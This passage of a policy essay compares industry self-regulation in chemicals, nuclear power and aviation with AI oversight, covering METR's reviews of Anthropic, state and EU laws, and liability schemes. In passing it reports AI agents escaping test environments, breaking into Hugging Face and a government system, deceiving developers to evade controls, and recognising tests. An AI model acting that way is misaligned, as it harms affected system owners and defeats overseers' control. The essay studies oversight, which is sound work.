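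- **Shared liability.** If a disaster uses up a plant's own $500 million of liability insurance, federal law makes the owners of all participating reactors help to pay, up to about $166 million per reactor.
- **The regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does its own inspections and can order a shutdown. If a company doesn't report a breach of federal rules, INPO must make sure that the NRC hears about it.

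The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) first tries to persuade a company to fix a problem. If the company still refuses, INPO goes to its board, and may eventually suspend the company's membership. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

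INPO gained this authority over time. Wallace recalls that some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and that senior executives responded by strengthening it. This is an encouraging precedent for new self-regulation arrangements in AI, but the nuclear executives had just seen one company's accident threaten all their businesses.

Nuclear plants have become much more reliable since then. Wallace compares a typical plant in the 1980s with one in 2011:

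| Measure | 1980s | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns a year | 7 | 0 |
| Workers' radiation exposure | Within legal limits | One sixth of the 1980s level |

These figures can't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. The comparison starts after INPO's founding, and the NRC was also changing its rules. Plant owners had a financial reason to improve even without INPO, because avoiding shutdowns increased their income. Researchers also can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals, because every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to INPO.

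In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives "the bulk of the credit" to the companies' own teams. INPO's main contribution may have been to spread good practices and make it hard for plants to hide poor performance. It has also missed problems, and in 2003 it added special inspections after leaks had corroded reactor parts at several plants. The evidence that INPO improved safety is good but mostly circumstantial, and there is no evidence of how well it would have worked without the NRC.

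### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's engineers to carry out checks on its behalf. This is co-regulation, because the FAA sets the rules and issues the final certificate. Delegation is compatible with large improvements in safety. Major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold.

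The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they dealt directly with its staff. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them itself. The FAA initially kept control of most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 to Boeing, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 in Indonesia, and again in March 2019 in Ethiopia, a faulty reading set it off repeatedly and the pilots lost control. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not know how much it had changed.

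A US House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight control software in a 2012 simulator test, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure from the company. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

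Boeing was also under pressure to catch up with a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Telling the FAA more about MCAS could have made that training more likely.

Boeing also had strong financial reasons to prevent a crash. The two accidents cost it more than $20 billion and kept the MAX out of service in the United States for 20 months. The threat of such losses didn't protect passengers, because the people making decisions underestimated the danger. This weakens Zuckerberg's argument that liability and customers will keep AI companies careful. Even a company that would suffer badly from a disaster needs someone who can challenge its belief that its product is safe.

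Delegating certification work to Boeing didn't create the flaw in MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, but it made the flaw easier to miss. In late 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it, partly by requiring the agency to approve each company representative. Like the FAA, AI evaluators depend on the developer for access and information, but they don't have anything like the FAA's power to ground aircraft.

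### When companies follow through

The three cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which conditions matter most. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested this more systematically by studying which American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves.

Plants kept their promises to police themselves more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that makes such a promise only to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* summarises the study as finding that regulators' "watchful eyes" did more than their "shaking fists" to make companies keep these promises. But penalties still matter for compliance with the law, and Short and Toffel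 conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to police themselves. A related study, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution after making such a commitment, but only if they already had clean records. Self-regulation seems to work best for companies that already follow the rules. This suggests that good behaviour by the most careful AI developers is weak evidence about what others will do under the same voluntary rules.

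### How AI compares

The cases point to four conditions that help self-regulation work:

| Condition | Chemicals, before 2005 | Nuclear power | Boeing and the 737 MAX | Leading AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used in the first decade | Higher insurance costs, suspension, shutdown | Large, but mostly after the crashes | None in the White House accord |
| Outside inspection | Not required | Other companies' experts and the NRC | FAA, relying heavily on Boeing staff | Auditors that each company chooses |
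| A regulator behind the rules | None for the codes | Strong | Strong on paper | Limited |
| Shared exposure to one company's accident | Reputation | Reputation and liability | Weak, since Boeing bore most of the losses | Reputation |

No single condition seems to be enough. Chemical companies had shared exposure, and later outside certification, but little changed. Boeing had a powerful regulator that didn't know enough. In nuclear power, the conditions strengthen one another. Inspectors find a problem, the insurer and fellow executives penalize the company for it, and the NRC can step in if the company still won't act.

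AI companies' shared exposure to accidents has been fairly weak so far. Anthropic warned investors about industry-wide damage, but its revenue kept growing quickly in the quarter of the Hugging Face breach. A much worse accident could change that. Lawmakers could also create shared exposure before one happens by making each developer help pay for the others' disasters, as nuclear companies do. Developers would then have a financial reason to insist on inspecting one another. A low limit on those payments would weaken the effect, and the nuclear scheme covers only about $16 billion per accident.

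Frontier AI shares one advantage with nuclear power: it has few companies. When people proposed copying INPO for offshore oil drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* argued that nuclear power was easier to organise than the oil industry because it had only 26 owners and 66 sites.

But AI companies compete much more fiercely than nuclear companies did when they founded INPO. Government regulation limited economic competition in electricity, so nuclear companies lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. An OpenAI engineer on loan to inspect Anthropic could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. Independent evaluators are therefore a more realistic choice for AI than inspectors from rival companies. Antitrust law may also make it hard for an AI industry body to punish its members, a problem King and Lenox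 note in the chemical industry.

AI models could change greatly in the two years between an inspector's visits, so INPO's continuous monitoring is a better example to follow than its site visits. Evaluators would need frequent access to AI companies' records, including during training.

AI also lacks a settled measure of safety comparable to the emissions that King and Lenox measured or the emergency shutdowns that INPO can count. A count of models' escapes from test environments would be useful, but a company that monitored its models poorly would find fewer escapes and look safer. An AI inspectorate would have to develop its standards while using them. INPO still revises its own standards after four decades, but it began with reactors whose basic design engineers understood well.

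The chemical and nuclear industries organised these programmes only after disasters. Three Mile Island was a fortunate warning because it frightened the whole nuclear industry but released little radiation. The AI incidents of 2026 could serve as a similar warning, but the promises that followed them still lack the inspections and penalties that made INPO hard for nuclear companies to ignore.

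## What do outside evaluators and laws add to self-regulation?

Outside evaluators have found weaknesses in Anthropic's safety claims that readers could not have found from its public reports. But evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them, and they can't make it change anything. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union add duties that a company can't choose to drop, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting certain incidents. These laws still let companies make most decisions about how much risk to take, and none appears to require a company to disclose its safety spending.

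### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with regular risk reports, which made it much more important that outsiders be able to check those reports. Anthropic says in the new policy only that it will "work towards" comprehensive, public outside review, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The nonprofit METR has since reviewed parts of two reports and separately studied how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up.

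| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR could see | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | February report, on AI that automates research | The report and some private material | The risk was very low, but the report didn't show it |
| October | August report, on misaligned models | Only the internal version of the report | The risk was probably low |
| November | August report, on AI that automates research | The internal version and extensive company data | The risk was low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |
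| November | The pace of Anthropic's research | Company data and interviews over 11 weeks | Progress was about twice as fast as before |

In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

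METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research by itself in key fields. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. This is a serious criticism, because a company that reaches the right answer by a poor method could easily get the next one wrong.

The review also covered a model that was no longer Anthropic's strongest. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says its conclusions don't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic already had models of that class in February, according to a reply by Amodei that thezvi reproduced.

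The October reviewers had the least access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, this reason for reassurance will weaken as the models become more capable.

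### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR had much better access for its November study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

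METR concluded that in October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

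That result depends on METR's choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and the causes add up, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI. Employees estimated that they worked up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

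METR couldn't rule out that it had overestimated or underestimated the acceleration. The real acceleration could be smaller because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be larger if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study.

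Access to unreleased models made a difference here. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that scores from public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the data.

METR also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's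 leading indicators.

METR wrote that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" by November.

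METR can say this publicly, but Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed the threshold and how to respond. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Evaluators depend on the company

Anthropic's redactions are the main weakness of the November study. They cover most of the key evidence in the roughly 100 pages that METR submitted, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

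McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and useful to rivals trying to go faster. That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, especially for anyone worried about a race, but not to withhold it from public officials, who could read it in confidence. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

Outside evaluations don't have to be heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies redacted almost nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about how agents might misbehave is probably less useful to a competitor than evidence about how to train better agents.

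The company also decides who gets access, when, and on what terms. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it first. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, although METR's reviews suggest it has resisted this so far. The companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite anyone, so the public may learn more about a fairly open developer's faults than a careless one's.

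### Four laws compared

| Law | Who it mainly binds | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | 1 January 2027 |
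| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

California counts a model among the largest if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. The EU's extra duties generally start at a tenth of that, 10²⁵ operations, and apply regardless of a company's revenue, so they can cover smaller companies.

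New York requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, the shortest general deadline among the American laws whose deadlines are well known. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", which its code of practice sets at 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The maximum fines differ much more. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is also $1 million for a first violation, but $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

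Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Three percent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The American fines therefore work mainly through bad publicity and the prospect of a state lawsuit, while an EU fine could affect a company's financial decisions.

Quick reporting also helps only if the law covers the incident. California's SB 53 mostly requires companies to report incidents that involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so the company may not have had to report it under SB 53. Reports also go to state officials, so even with these deadlines, the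 Australian government wouldn't necessarily have learned any sooner that an OpenAI agent had entered its system.

The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House accord also calls for outside auditors, but a company could abandon that commitment without a legal penalty. The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away, a long time given how quickly the models are improving.

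### When a company's own rules become law

California's SB 53 turns part of self-regulation into co-regulation. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, protects model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using models internally. The state's attorney general can sue for a fine if the company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it.

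But the company still chooses how strict the rule is. It can also loosen or withdraw the rule later, as long as it publishes a significant change and the reason for it within 30 days. This stops a company from quietly ignoring a promise.

Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, called the framework weaker than the policy and said it had no binding provisions on internal deployment, as quoted by thezvi. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. His argument is reasonable, because a company that could be fined for every outdated detail would write a vaguer policy. But it also means that a state may not be able to enforce everything in a company's best-known safety document.

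A law could correct this by setting minimum contents for companies' frameworks, such as a threshold at which a company must stop. The EU's AI Act comes closer because it requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they promise in their own frameworks.

None of these laws appears to require companies to report how much they spend on safety. California's list of what a framework must contain does not include budgets, staff numbers or safety compute. The EU requires companies to document the compute used to train a model, but not how they divide their compute between safety and capabilities. Its code of practice asks companies to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money and compute. Officials could use that provision to ask companies about these resources, but it does not require companies to publish amounts that the public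 could compare.

### Does EU law cover internal tests?

The EU may soon test how far its law applies to what AI companies do inside their own labs. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

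Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. The act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes deliberate trials outside a laboratory. Because OpenAI meant to keep its models contained, it could argue that its tests were still laboratory tests when the models escaped.

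The Commission has a reasonable reply, which is that the act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the models' "development", as well as from their sale and use. "Development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. This reply is stronger for models already on the market, or closely related to ones that were, than for an experimental model the company never sold.

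The outcome matters because many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing. If the exemption covers those stages, the EU can still regulate the finished model, but a developer could run its most dangerous systems internally for months with little oversight. California's law at least requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

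### Testing with the power to block a model

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block model releases. Mandatory testing backed by that power would fix the central weakness of METR's reviews, because an evaluator's concerns could lead to a decision that binds the company. It would also apply to developers that would never volunteer for a review.

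The value of outside oversight depends heavily on whether the tests are good enough. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and METR wasn't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. A government could give the public false confidence by approving every model that passed, or block nearly every model by demanding proof of safety. Controls on releases also wouldn't cover a dangerous model that a company uses only for its own research.

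Anthropic's proposed legislation was more cautious than that position suggests. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws.

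Calvin objected that this set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model and seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous models themselves. Anthropic had based the bill on the Frontier Act, and thezvi thought it was stronger than that act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would replace. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

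Requiring a court's approval sensibly protects against officials blocking a model for political reasons. The bigger problem is the requirement that a catastrophe be "imminent." METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and was still very uncertain about how fast its models were improving. A government with less access would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was about to happen, and by the time it could, a court order might come too late. Congress could keep the court's role but lower the standard, for example to a substantial risk that the company can't rule out.

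In an earlier debate, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued that safety advocates should accept a narrower deal, in which federal rules on transparency, and perhaps testing, would override state laws on those issues only. Companies would no longer have to follow several versions of one rule, but the deal would also stop state experiments such as Illinois's audits. The trade therefore makes sense only if the federal rule is at least as strong.

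### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the government license private regulators to oversee AI. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and the regulators would write detailed rules to achieve them and check compliance. Every AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw the licence of any that failed.

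Private regulators could pay the salaries that AI experts command and revise their rules faster than a legislature could. Competition would also reward them for finding cheaper or less disruptive ways to reach the same level of safety. Because their authority would come from the government, a developer could switch to another licensed regulator but couldn't opt out of oversight.

Letting developers choose their regulator is also the plan's main danger, because they will be tempted to pick the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. The conflict could be worse in AI, because there are so few frontier developers that losing one might ruin a regulator. The government could remove much of this pressure by assigning regulators to developers and paying the regulators from an industry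 levy, but this would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

An AI regulator's results are also hard to measure. A government can't judge the regulator by the number of catastrophes, as it can judge a private food inspector by how many people fall ill, because the first catastrophe might be the one that regulation was meant to prevent. It would have to use substitutes, such as escapes from test environments or the results of surprise inspections.

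Some versions of the scheme would be voluntary and offer companies legal protection for joining. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed letting developers use certification by an approved private body to help defend themselves against lawsuits over harm. Such protection might attract companies quickly, but it would weaken liability before anyone knew whether the certifiers were any good.

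### Liability for disasters that nearly happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages after a smaller accident if the same conduct could have caused a much larger one. This liability is meant to address disasters too large for any company to pay for.

Suppose an escaped model does $1 million of damage, and a court finds that it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was $100 million. Under Weil's approach, the company would pay this in addition to the $1 million, while it still had the money. This would give the company a reason to prevent near misses and its rivals a reason to check their own systems.

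The weak point is the 1 in 10,000 estimate, because experts disagree about such probabilities by large factors. If the true chance were 1 in a million, the extra charge should be only $1 million. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary compensation, and in this example they would be 100 times as large, so legislators might have to create a separate fine instead. Some dangerous conduct also causes no accident, so nobody would be able to sue over it.

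Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, which could take effect earlier. Because an insurer would have its own money at risk, it would want to inspect a developer's records before setting a price, and could charge more if the company refused. But insurers may be unwilling to cover the largest AI risks at any affordable price. Compulsory insurance would then effectively ban some models unless the government covered losses above a limit. If that limit were too low, the public would pay for the worst disasters.
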